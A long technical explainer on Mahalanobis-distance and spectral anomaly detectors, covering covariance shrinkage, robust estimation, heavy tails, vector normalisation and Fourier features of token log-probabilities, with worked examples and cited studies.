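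Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2024), in *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection*, describe a version for data with infinitely many dimensions, such as curves. It changes the weight of each squared deviation from 1/λ to λ/(λ + α)², where α is a constant that the operator chooses, instead of dropping directions below a cut-off. Directions with variance λ far above α keep nearly their full weight, while those with variance far below α get a weight close to zero. The method therefore still misses an anomaly confined to these low-variance directions.

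Dropping whole features carries a similar risk. Tonini and colleagues had to drop some of the paper machine's 119 variables because some of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Their procedure predicts each variable from all the others and computes 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the others explain. It removes the variable with the highest value, then repeats until every value is below 5. Length and time, which have a correlation of 0.9, each have a value of 5.26, so the procedure would drop one of them. The long, fast response would then have a d² of 4, below the 99% threshold of 6.63 for a single feature.

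The *pseudo-inverse* makes the formula computable when S has no inverse. It inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives the directions with zero eigenvalues a weight of zero. With 60 cases and 768 features, the score therefore ignores at least 709 directions, and it misses any deviation in a direction where the reference cases don't vary. Giving those directions an infinite weight instead would flag practically every new normal case, because with fewer cases than features, normal cases also deviate in them. One could still argue for an infinite weight, since a deviation in a direction that never varied ought to be extremely surprising, and the general definition that Zozoulenko and colleagues adopt does allow an infinite distance.

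The pseudo-inverse is least reliable when n is close to p, because the smallest non-zero eigenvalues are then almost zero and dominate d². Adding reference cases can therefore make this detector worse at first and improve it only later.

A *diagonal* covariance matrix keeps the variance of each feature and sets every covariance to zero. It requires estimating only p numbers, and it has an inverse whenever every feature varies. *MMDCP* (2025) uses one because S has no inverse in high dimensions, and Naagarajan and Streif's activation score also uses one. But a diagonal matrix ignores correlations, so the long, slow response and the long, fast one both get a d² of 8. The chi-square threshold also becomes inaccurate, because correlated features tend to be extreme together. In this example, about 3% of normal responses, rather than 1%, would exceed the threshold of 9.21.

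Ignoring the correlations between features can still improve detection. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) compares Bayesian versions of the score on embeddings of different sizes. At every size tested, a model with diagonal covariance beat one with a single full covariance matrix shared by all classes on near-OOD cases. The version with a full matrix for each class stopped improving at 128 features.

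*Shrinkage* lies between the full and the diagonal matrix. The version that Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004 replaces S with

(1 − α)S + αmI,

where m is the average eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αm, so they all move towards their average and none can be zero. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) explains the compromise. S is right on average but unstable when features outnumber cases, while the identity matrix is stable but may be far from the truth. The method estimates from the data the mixture with the smallest expected squared error.

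If α is 0.2, an eigenvalue whose true value is 1 but which is 0.09 in S rises to 0.27, and its excess weight falls from almost 12 to under 4. But the formula also raises eigenvalues that are truly small. In the length-and-time example, the variances of 1.9 and 0.1 become 1.72 and 0.28. The long, fast response still stands out, with a d² of 29 instead of 80, but the subtler anomaly at (0.7, −0.7) drops from 9.8 to 3.5, well below the threshold.

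*Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2012) explains that the 2004 formula captures most of the possible improvement over S when p is large compared with n or when the true eigenvalues are close together. The formula hardly improves on S when n is much larger than p or the eigenvalues are widely dispersed, because it applies the same α to every eigenvalue. Nonlinear shrinkage corrects each eigenvalue by its own amount, which requires estimating the true eigenvalues, as *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) describes.

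Another problem for anomaly detection is that the 2004 formula minimises the error in the covariance matrix, where large eigenvalues matter most, but d² depends on the inverse, where small ones matter most. Ledoit and Péché derive a separate correction for the inverse. Correcting the eigenvalues also does not change the eigenvectors of S, which contain errors too. In an example with true variances between 5 and 6, Ledoit and Péché found that the leading eigenvector deviates considerably from the true one when there are fewer than ten cases per feature.

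### A robot that inspects gauges

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) encountered these problems with a monitor for a walking robot that films gauges in offices and industrial sites (*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*). They trained one *world model*, a network that predicts the next frame of a video, on successful inspections and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. They used videos spoiled by glare, shadow or blur as the anomalies.

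For each model, they used separate calibration videos, 45 successes and 37 failures, to set the normal range of an anomaly score. A video's score was the highest score of any pair of successive frames, and the threshold was the 90%, 95% or 100% quantile of the calibration scores. The monitor called a video anomalous if its scores exceeded the thresholds of both models. One of the seven scores they compared was the squared Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal representation.

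The Mahalanobis distance flagged all 53 anomalous videos at every threshold. The second-best score, the error in predicting the next frame's representation, flagged 91% at the 90% threshold and 77% at the 95% threshold. Ho and colleagues still judged the prediction error more reliable, because the distance "was prone to overfitting to the calibration set". They attributed the overfitting to unstable inversion of the covariance matrix, which can make a valid inspection seem anomalous just because it looks different from the calibration videos. Shrinkage and dimension reduction made the distance more stable but also made normal and anomalous videos harder to tell apart.

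The published accuracies on normal videos don't show how severe the overfitting was. For the Mahalanobis distance, they are exactly 90%, 95% and 100% at the 90%, 95% and 100% thresholds, for both successes and failures. These can't be shares of the test set, which had 45 successes and 37 failures, because 90% of 45 is 40.5 videos. They are what one would expect from scoring the calibration videos themselves. If they were computed that way, the false-alarm rate on new videos is unknown, and the perfect detection rate means little, because an overfitted covariance matrix also gives large distances to new normal videos.

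The timing fits this interpretation. The videos lasted ten seconds on average, and at the 95% threshold successful inspections exceeded the failure model's limit about nine seconds before a human observer could classify them. The distance apparently crossed the threshold almost as soon as a new video began.

### Outliers that hide themselves

If the reference set contains anomalies, they shift the mean and widen the covariance, which lowers their own scores. Statisticians call this *masking*.

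A single outlier shows how it works. Suppose nine reference cases have the value 0 on some feature and the tenth has the value a. The mean is a/10, so the outlier deviates from it by 9a/10. The sample variance is a²/10. The outlier's d² is therefore 0.81a² divided by 0.1a², or 8.1, however large a is. In general, a case that belongs to its own reference set cannot exceed

d² = (n − 1)²/n,

for any number of features. With ten cases and two features, the limit of 8.1 is below the 99% threshold of 9.21, so the detector can never flag anything in its reference set.

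The limit also follows from a result in *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019). For Gaussian data, n/(n − 1)² times the d² of a reference case follows a Beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. With ten cases and two features, the correct 99% threshold for d² is about 5.9. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) applies this result to text classification by adding each new text to the reference set, recomputing the mean and covariance, and taking the threshold from the Beta distribution. This is sound when only the new text might be anomalous.

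Several outliers can mask one another, and changing the threshold does not fix this. If 20% of the reference cases share a fault that shifts one feature to the same extreme value, each of those cases is at most two standard deviations from the mean on that feature, however extreme the value is. The monitor will then treat future cases of the fault as normal. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* illustrates a related effect in image models, where outliers in the reference data that lie in the direction of the anomalies reduce the anomalies' measured distance. Heavy-tailed features can cause masking even when the reference set contains no faults.

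*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) compares the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with a robust version, which resists contamination, on chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Using two of the measurements, the ordinary distance shows three mild outliers and the robust version shows eight. The outliers also produced a correlation of −0.37 between the two measurements, compared with 0.10 in the robust estimate. With all 13 measurements, the ordinary distance flags no wines, although seven stand out clearly in the robust version.

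### The minimum covariance determinant

The robust version in the wine example uses the *minimum covariance determinant* (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s. MCD finds the most tightly packed group of h cases, where h is between half and all of the reference set, and estimates the mean and covariance from that group alone. It measures tightness by the determinant of the group's covariance matrix, the product of its eigenvalues, which grows with the volume of the ellipsoid around the group.

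Trying every possible group would take too long, so the usual algorithm, FastMCD, searches as follows:

1. Draw p + 1 cases at random and compute their mean and covariance matrix. This is the smallest number that can give an invertible matrix, and a small draw is more likely to be free of outliers.
2. Compute the distance of all n cases from that mean, using that matrix, and keep the h nearest.
3. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of those h cases, measure all the distances again, and keep the h nearest. This *concentration step* can never increase the determinant.
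4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 from many random draws, with two concentration steps each. Continue the ten most promising until the determinant stops falling, and choose the group with the lowest.
5. Multiply its covariance matrix by a correction factor, because the central cases vary less than normal data as a whole.
6. Compute every case's distance once more, drop those above the 97.5% chi-square threshold, and estimate the final mean and covariance from the rest.

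The *breakdown value* of an estimate is the smallest share of cases that can make it useless when replaced by arbitrary values. A single case can ruin the ordinary mean and covariance. *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) gives the MCD a breakdown value of 50% if h is half the reference set and 25% if h is three quarters of it. These figures assume far more cases than features (n much larger than p). With 300 cases and 100 features, the exact formula in Hubert and colleagues gives a breakdown value of a third, or 100 bad cases, even for the most robust choice of h.

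Ignoring half the data makes the estimate less precise when the reference set is clean. With two Gaussian features and h set to half the cases, the variances from step 5 are 6% as efficient as the ordinary ones, so they need about 17 times as many cases for the same precision. Step 6 raises the efficiency to 45.5% with two features and 82% with ten. Small samples can also bias the estimate. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) reports that some implementations of FastMCD seemed to underestimate the covariance with fewer than about 60 cases, which would make d² too large.

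An operator seldom knows how contaminated the reference set is, which makes h hard to choose. Li and Jin propose increasing h gradually and watching the distance of the nearest excluded case. That distance tends to grow while a separate group of outliers remains excluded and to fall once they enter the estimate, so the method stops at the first clear peak. On measurements of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes, it chose 99 of the genuine notes and 85 of the counterfeits, where a fixed rule would take 75 of each. Nobody knows which of those notes are outliers, so the example shows only that the method adapts to the data.

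The MCD also can't distinguish faulty cases from legitimate but less common ones. If 60% of an airline's trusted responses concern flight changes and 40% refunds, the tightest half, which the MCD uses to estimate the mean and covariance, may consist entirely of flight changes. The monitor would then flag refunds. Estimating a separate mean and covariance for each kind of response would avoid this, but requires enough cases of each kind.

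The method is hard to use with many features. The covariance matrix of any h cases has a determinant of zero unless h is greater than the number of features, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five cases per feature, which is about 18,000 for a vector of 3,584 activations. The random draws stop working at far fewer features. If 20% of the reference set is contaminated, a draw of three cases is clean about half the time, but a draw of 101 is clean only about once in six billion. A later algorithm, DetMCD, avoids this problem by starting from six fixed estimates instead of random draws.

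Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, combine the MCD with shrinkage so that it works even when features outnumber cases. They mix the covariance matrix of each group of cases with a fixed target, such as the identity matrix if the features have been rescaled, and look for the group whose mixed matrix has the lowest determinant. They recommend the least mixing that keeps the mixed matrix's largest eigenvalue at no more than 50 times its smallest. Hubert and colleagues report that the estimator does well in simulations with up to 1,000 features.

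Regularising the MCD has the same drawback as ordinary shrinkage. If a direction's true variance is less than a fiftieth of the largest, it will be overestimated, and small anomalies along that direction will score too low. Regularisation also makes the scores depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the activations can change regularised MCD distances but not ordinary ones.

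## Where the Gaussian model fails

Mahalanobis scores can mislead even with enough clean reference data to estimate the mean and covariance accurately, because distributions of very different shapes can share both. The chi-square thresholds are derived for Gaussian data, and for some other distributions a larger d² does not even mean a rarer case.

### Heavy tails

The *Student t* distribution resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. Lowering its *degrees of freedom* makes the tails heavier and extreme values more common. The table applies the thresholds that would be right for a Gaussian to a single Student t feature with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

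| Intended false-alarm rate | Gaussian threshold (standard deviations) | Actual false-alarm rate | Threshold needed for the intended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.58 | 2.1% | 3.37 |
| 0.1% | 3.29 | 1.1% | 7.46 |
| 0.001% | 4.42 | 0.46% | 35 |

The Gaussian formula underestimates the false-alarm rate more severely as the threshold gets stricter. At the loosest setting, the detector raises twice as many false alarms as intended, and at the strictest, about 460 times as many. At the strictest setting, an operator who expects ten false alarms in a million daily responses would get about 4,600. Setting the threshold from trusted cases instead would restore the intended rate, but a fault would then have to shift the feature by about 35 standard deviations to stand out.

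With many features, the false-alarm rate can depend on whether they become extreme together. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and in half of all normal cases every deviation from the mean is 10% larger than usual, while in the other half it is 10% smaller. Each feature on its own looks almost perfectly Gaussian, and a 1% threshold on one feature flags 1.1% of normal cases, so checking the features one at a time would not reveal the problem. But d² averages about 1,200 in the first half and 800 in the second. The 1% chi-square threshold of 1,107 flags about 96% of the first half, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 48%.

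A Student t distribution with 2 or fewer degrees of freedom has infinite variance. The sample variance then tends to grow with the size of the reference set, because a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous value. With 1 degree of freedom, half of all values lie between −1 and 1, yet the estimated standard deviation is typically about 12 with 100 reference cases and about 118 with 10,000. A fault that sets the feature to 50 has a d² of about 18 with the smaller set, above the 99% threshold of 6.63, but about 0.18 with the larger set, so the monitor misses it. The false-alarm rate also falls, from about 2% to 0.2%, which can hide the loss of sensitivity.

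Recorded quantities usually have limits, so their variance is finite. A time-out caps latency, for example, but the estimated variance can keep growing until the reference set contains cases near the cap. A robust estimate, such as the minimum covariance determinant, avoids this growth by using only the central cases. The data's tails remain heavy, so the thresholds still need correcting.

### Clusters and unequal spreads

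In the earlier example of refunds centred on (−3, 0) and flight changes centred on (3, 0), a single Gaussian gives its lowest anomaly score to the midpoint, where the true density is only about 2% of the density at either centre. The fit is also too lax beyond the clusters, because the gap between them raises the variance of the first feature from 1 to 10. A response has to lie 6.6 within-cluster standard deviations beyond the centre of its own cluster before d² passes the 99% threshold. Moving the clusters further apart makes both errors worse.

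Fitting a single Gaussian to several clusters distorts the model only in the directions in which the cluster centres differ. The centres of ten clusters differ in at most nine directions, so with 1,000 features at least 991 directions are unaffected. This may be why a single Gaussian did well on Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers but not on Ren and colleagues' near-OOD photographs, where the signal was in the high-variance directions.

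The class-conditional distance solves the midpoint problem, but it still uses one covariance matrix for all classes. That matrix is the average of the individual classes' matrices, weighted by class size, so the distance understates how unusual a point is relative to a tight class and overstates it relative to a spread-out one.

Suppose refunds are formulaic, with a variance of 0.25 on some feature, and flight changes are more varied, with a variance of 1.75. If the two are equally common and far apart on other features, the shared variance is 1. A threshold set to flag 1% of normal cases then flags about 5% of flight changes and almost no refunds. A fault that shifts a refund by four of the refunds' standard deviations triggers an alert only 12% of the time, compared with 92% if the detector used the refunds' own variance. Raising the threshold until the overall false-alarm rate is 1% would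 leave nearly all the false alarms on flight changes and make the detector even less sensitive to faulty refunds.

Müller and Hein measured this mismatch in networks that classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They compared each class's variance with the shared variance over all directions and averaged the squared relative difference. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, so class variances typically differed from the shared one by about half. It was 0.05, or a difference of about 22%, for a vision transformer (ViT) trained with *augreg*, which combines data augmentation and regularisation. The Mahalanobis distance also detected anomalies best with the augreg network. Three networks are too few to show that more equal variances were the reason, especially as the other two also had heavier tails.

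### Anomalies that look too normal

With p Gaussian features, normal cases lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about √p from the mean. Almost none are near the centre, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume. Statisticians call the region containing nearly all cases the *typical set*.

Faults much milder than the complete collapse described earlier can also escape detection. With 1,000 features, a fault that shrinks every deviation by 10% lowers the average d² from 1,000 to 810. Faulty inputs then almost always score lower than normal ones, so the AUROC is close to 0. A second threshold that flags values below about 890 would catch 98% of these cases.

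The *typicality* score detects both unusually large and unusually small Mahalanobis distances by measuring how far a case's log-density is from the average for normal data. For a Gaussian, the score is |d² − p|/2, where d is the Mahalanobis distance and p is the number of dimensions. It still misses a fault that increases variation in some directions and reduces it in others if the changes cancel in d².

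Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found anomalies that looked too normal in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. They used two clinical datasets, TUAB (over 2,300 participants, with labels for normal and abnormal recordings) and CAUEEG (1,122 participants, with labels for normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia). They created anomalies by altering the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as using the wrong filter or plugging in electrodes in the wrong order.

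One detector used a generative model to estimate the probability density of normal recordings. When Bomatter and Gouk removed activity above 15 Hz, the model gave the altered recordings a higher density than the originals. Low density therefore failed as an anomaly score, with an AUROC of 0.016 on TUAB and 0.007 on CAUEEG. Using typicality as the score instead raised the AUROC to 0.975 and 0.989, respectively.

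They also tested the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance on the activations of a network trained to predict the clinical labels. The table gives its AUROC.

| Alteration | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages measured against a different electrode (Cz) | 0.851 | 0.925 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.775 | 0.799 |
| Sampling rate of 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| Activity above 15 Hz removed (low-pass filter) | 0.541 | 0.519 |
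| Activity below 2 Hz removed (high-pass filter) | 0.348 | 0.263 |
| Activity below 4 Hz removed | 0.321 | 0.252 |
| Activity below 8 Hz removed | 0.285 | 0.153 |

Under high-pass filtering, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on both datasets, and its performance fell further as the filter removed more of the signal. With an 8 Hz cutoff on CAUEEG, a filtered recording scored higher than an unfiltered one only about 15% of the time. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.847 in that case, but the reversed score would fail on the first three alterations, and an operator would not know in advance which kind of alteration to expect.

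Bomatter and Gouk do not explain the failure. One conjecture is that slow waves carry much of the power in an EEG, so removing them shrinks the network's activations towards values near the class means. Their results for the *energy score*, which rises when a classifier's raw scores for all classes are low, fit this conjecture because smaller activations could produce lower raw scores. The energy score detected high-pass filtering increasingly well as the filter got stronger, up to an AUROC of 0.792.

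Low-pass filtering also removes variation, but detection with the Mahalanobis distance stayed near chance, which is evidence against a simple version of the conjecture. The conjecture needs the further assumption that the network relies mainly on slow activity. Comparing the size of the activations and the average d² before and after filtering would test it.

Even if the conjecture is right, adding a lower threshold might not help much. An AUROC of 0.153 means that filtered recordings tend to have smaller distances than normal ones, but those distances may still fall within the normal range. Typicality under the generative model did only slightly better than chance on the same 8 Hz filter, with AUROCs of 0.546 and 0.589.

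### Vectors of varying length

The *norm* of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the features are Gaussian, the squared norm averages ‖μ‖² plus the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ, and with many features it usually stays close to that average. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the norm is about 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, or 2% of the norm.

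Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the activations of SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features. The norms of the real activations varied far more than those of vectors sampled from the fitted Gaussians, both between classes and within them. The real activations also had heavy tails in the individual directions they plotted. We would expect such tails if a common factor stretched or shrank all the features together, as in the 10% example above.

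The score then depended strongly on the norm of the activation vector, so images with longer vectors tended to get larger distances whether or not they were anomalies. Müller and Hein attribute this to the large differences in average norm between classes. Detection improved when they lengthened the vectors of anomalous images and got worse when they shortened them.

Many anomalies had fairly short vectors, so the detector accepted them. This also explains why earlier researchers found, to their puzzlement, that the distance often missed black or single-colour images. Such images contain little variation and tend to produce small activations. In 17 tests with simple synthetic images, the distance missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of the tests with SwinV2 and in 14 with a network based on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

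Müller and Hein's remedy, *Mahalanobis++*, divides each vector by its norm before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distance. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. The method needs no retraining and has nothing to tune. The table gives the average FPR@95, the share of anomalies the detector accepts as normal, over five sets of anomalous images.

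| Network | Original vectors | Unit length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation improved detection for 41 of the 44 networks. The average gain was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without one ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive objective, that improved from 95.5% to 44.5%. The number of failed synthetic tests fell to zero for all three networks that Müller and Hein highlight. Normalisation helped the relative distance less, improving it from 41.8% to 38.9%.

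Two of the three networks that did not improve were ViTs trained with the augreg recipe. Their norms already varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts, so normalisation had little to correct and may have removed useful information.

Dividing by the norm also made the class variances more alike. The measure of mismatch fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. If every class had the same false-alarm rate, they would come from over 900 classes, assuming about 50 test images per class, so some classes still trigger far more false alarms than others.

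The normalised distance cannot detect an anomaly that changes only the length of an activation vector, since halving every activation leaves the score the same. If high-pass filtering only shortened the EEG network's activation vectors, normalisation would raise the AUROC only to 0.5. Normalisation also doesn't separate clusters within a class, and it can't make the data exactly Gaussian, because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. It doesn't use all the information in the class means either, since the class contrast that Kim and Yoon measured improved even the normalised distance.

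### How far to normalise

Janiak and colleagues asked why the Mahalanobis distance works with some image networks and fails with others, and whether unit length is always the right choice. In a study first released in 2025 and revised in March 2026, they used ImageNet as normal data and tested networks from the ViT, DeiT3, BEiTv2, EVA02, CLIP, MAE and DINOv2 families. The networks differ in architecture, pre-training data, and whether their developers fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

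The anomalies came from the same five sets that Müller and Hein used. Janiak and colleagues treat NINCO and SSB-Hard as near-OOD. NINCO contains photographs that people have checked to make sure they show no ImageNet objects, and SSB-Hard contains classes that resemble those in ImageNet. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (photographs of living things), OpenImages-O (varied everyday photographs) and Textures.

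For the unmodified distance, the average FPR@95 over the five sets ranged from 25.3% for a large ViT to 56.5% for a version of EVA02. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of FPR@95. One EVA02 network classified 82.0% of ImageNet images correctly but had an FPR@95 of 53.4%, while a ViT with 78.5% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 35.7%.

They found a better guide in the geometry of the normal data, which an operator can measure without any anomalies. It combines two quantities:

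- *Local intrinsic dimensionality*, m, estimates how many directions the data spread in around a typical case. If the data locally fill an m-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ, so doubling the distance quadruples the number when m is 2. Janiak and colleagues estimated m from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours.
- The *spectral slope*, s, measures how quickly the variance within classes falls from one eigendirection to the next. They sorted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of the variance.

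Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have a lower FPR@95, with a correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which good detection needs tighter classes when the data spread in fewer local directions. The correlation covers only image networks with ImageNet as normal data, so a threshold on m|s| based on it may not work for other systems.

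They also generalised Mahalanobis++ by dividing each vector by a chosen power of its norm:

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

Setting β to 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives it unit length. Values in between reduce differences in length without removing them. For example, β = 0.5 rescales vectors of length 16 and 64 to lengths of 4 and 8. A negative β exaggerates the differences, and a β above 1 makes the longer vector the shorter one.

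To choose β without seeing anomalies, the method computes m|s| for values of β from −2 to 2 and picks the value at the most pronounced turning point inside that range. The table gives the average FPR@95 for a main group of 12 networks and a larger group of 21.

| Normalisation | 12 networks | 21 networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| Unit length (β = 1) | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| Tuned β | 35.3% | 37.2% |

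Most of the gain came from normalising to unit length, and tuning added less than one point. Unit length did better than the tuned version on six of the 21 networks. Unit length did worse than no normalisation on four, including two augreg ViTs, which agrees with Müller and Hein's finding. On a large EVA02 network, the tuned version did worse than both unit length and no normalisation, with an FPR@95 of 40.2% compared with 37.0% for no normalisation.

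The correlation also gives only limited support to the rule for choosing β. Across networks, a low m|s| correlates with good detection, but within one network the turning point the rule selects is usually a maximum of m|s|. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not determine the best β within one, so the evidence for the rule is its measured performance.

Near-OOD images remained hard to detect. Across the 12 networks, the tuned distance accepted 57.8% of near-OOD images on average, compared with 59.0% for unit length. For far-OOD images, the averages were 20.2% and 20.6%.

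### Changing the model of normal data

Normalisation keeps the Gaussian formula and changes the vectors. The alternative is to keep the vectors and replace the Gaussian with something more flexible.

A *Gaussian mixture* describes normal data as a weighted sum of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance matrix, and scores a case by its log-density under the whole mixture. The mixture corrects the midpoint error and handles unequal covariances. It can also approximate moderately heavy tails if a broad component shares its centre with a narrow one. But a case at the exact centre of a component still scores as highly normal, so the mixture can still miss anomalies that suppress variation.

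The main drawback of a mixture is that it needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 3,584 features contains about 6.4 million distinct numbers, and the operator has to estimate a separate matrix for each component from that component's share of the reference set. Müller and Hein report that mixtures have worked in small settings with changes to how the network is trained, but that attempts to add them to existing ImageNet networks have so far failed.

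A *nearest-neighbour* detector makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It scores a case by its distance to, say, the tenth-closest reference case. A case in the empty region between two clusters gets a high score because no reference cases are nearby. One enormous value in the reference set doesn't affect scores elsewhere, so the detector can still find anomalies when the variance is infinite. But normal cases in a heavy tail have few neighbours and will trigger false alarms unless the threshold allows for them.

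Nearest-neighbour detectors usually use Euclidean distance, which lacks the Mahalanobis distance's sensitivity to directions with little variance. Suppose 999 independent features have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 0.1. A fault that shifts the last feature by five standard deviations adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but only 0.25 to a squared Euclidean distance that averages about 2,000 between two normal cases. Like the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance also misses anomalies near the mean. With p features of variance 1, the squared distance between two normal cases averages 2p, while the squared distance from the mean to a normal case averages p. A case at the mean therefore tends to be closer to the reference cases than they are to one another.

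Nearest neighbours did worse on average than the Mahalanobis distance in both studies of ImageNet networks. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, nearest neighbours had an average FPR@95 of 48.9%, compared with 42.5% for the original Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the normalised one. Across the 21 networks of Janiak and colleagues, the averages were 42.3%, 40.4% and 37.6%, in the same order.

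A *multivariate Student t* distribution replaces the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed density proportional to

(1 + d²/ν)^(−(ν + p)/2),

where ν is the degrees of freedom and d² uses a scale matrix in place of the covariance matrix. The scale matrix exists even when the variance is infinite. Fitting the distribution gives each reference case a weight of (ν + p)/(ν + d²), so extreme cases have less influence on the estimate.

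The multivariate t density always falls as d² rises, so with the same centre and a scale matrix proportional to the covariance matrix, it ranks cases exactly as the Gaussian does and has the same AUROC. Only better estimates of the centre and the matrix can improve the ranking. The main benefit of the t model is a threshold that allows for heavy tails, but this can greatly reduce sensitivity. With 1,000 features and 30 degrees of freedom, each feature is hard to tell from a Gaussian, yet the correct 99% threshold for d², measured with the covariance matrix, is about 1,900, compared with 1,107 under the Gaussian model. A fault that adds 25 to d² would be almost impossible to notice.

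When the heavy tails come from a common factor that scales all the features, dividing each feature vector by its norm is often better than fitting a Student t model because it removes the factor, completely if the mean is zero. The Student t model only allows for the factor, but it keeps information about length, so it suits cases where length might reveal a fault. It doesn't correct for clusters or unequal covariances, and it assumes that the tails are equally heavy in every direction.

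The best detector seems to depend on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm*, compared many detectors on smaller image collections and found that the best ones varied with the geometry of the activations and with how far the anomalies were from normal data. They trained a predictor that uses eight geometric measurements of a network, and no anomalies for that network, to recommend a shortlist of detectors. When they trained it on one network design and applied it to another, the best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best available detector than any single fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55–80%. This comparison favours the shortlist, because an operator without examples of anomalies would not know which shortlisted detector was best.

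## How Fourier scores are computed from model sequences

To compute a Fourier score, an operator chooses a sequence, subtracts its mean, applies a window, takes the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), and squares the magnitude of each component. The operator then derives a few features from the squared magnitudes and compares those features with their values in the reference set. Many published detectors skip some of these steps.

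### From a sequence to its periodogram

For a language model, the usual sequence is the log-probability of each token, but others can be computed from the same record. *HALT* (2026), a method for detecting *hallucinations* (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), starts from the top 20 log-probabilities at each token. It computes their average, the rank of the chosen token, and the entropy of the alternatives, which is high when several other tokens were about equally probable. Each quantity gives a sequence with one value per token.

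Frequency has a clear meaning only if the values are evenly spaced. Tokens are evenly spaced by position, but requests arrive at irregular times, so an operator has to average their latencies by the minute or hour first.

For a sequence x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, … of N values, component k of the DFT is

Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N),

where the sum runs from n = 0 to N − 1 and i is the square root of −1. Since e^(−iθ) = cos θ − i sin θ, the formula multiplies the sequence by a cosine and a sine that each complete k cycles over its length, then adds up the products. The result is large if the sequence rises and falls in step with that oscillation. Using both a cosine and a sine means that it doesn't matter where in its cycle the oscillation starts.

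The periodogram is

Pₖ = |Xₖ|²/N,

which estimates the power at a frequency of k/N cycles per step. Components k and N − k have the same size when the values are real numbers, so those from 0 to N/2 are enough. The highest frequency is therefore 1/2, or one cycle every two steps.

Component 0 is the sum of the values, so it depends only on their mean. If 200 log-probabilities have a mean of −2 and a variance of 4, P₀ is 800 while the other components average about 4. Subtracting the mean sets P₀ to zero.

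Every DFT component completes a whole number of cycles over the sequence, so an oscillation that completes 20½ cycles in 200 tokens has no component of its own. Its power leaks across the spectrum, and the four nearest frequencies contain only about 90% of it. Applying a *window* to the sequence before the transform reduces this leakage. The common Hann window multiplies each value by ½ − ½ cos(2πn/N), which falls to zero at both ends of the sequence. Those four frequencies then contain over 99% of the power.

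Windowing is a drawback for monitoring because it makes the first and last few tokens barely affect the score. It also spreads an oscillation that completes a whole number of cycles in the sequence over three components instead of one. The mean must be subtracted before windowing, because the window would turn a constant into a slow oscillation.

### Features of the spectrum

The periodogram of a 200-token response has 100 values above frequency zero, and each is a noisy estimate, so detectors usually summarise them. The sums below run from k = 1 to N/2.

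*Band power* is the sum of Pₖ over a chosen range of frequencies. Dividing it by the total gives the share of the fluctuation in that range.

The *spectral centroid* is the average frequency, weighted by power:

C = Σₖ (k/N) Pₖ / Σₖ Pₖ.

It is low if the values drift slowly and high if they jump back and forth.

The *spectral entropy* measures how evenly the power is spread. If pₖ is the share of the total power in component k, then

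H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

Spectral entropy is 0 when one frequency has all the power and log₂(N/2), its maximum, when all frequencies have equal power. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

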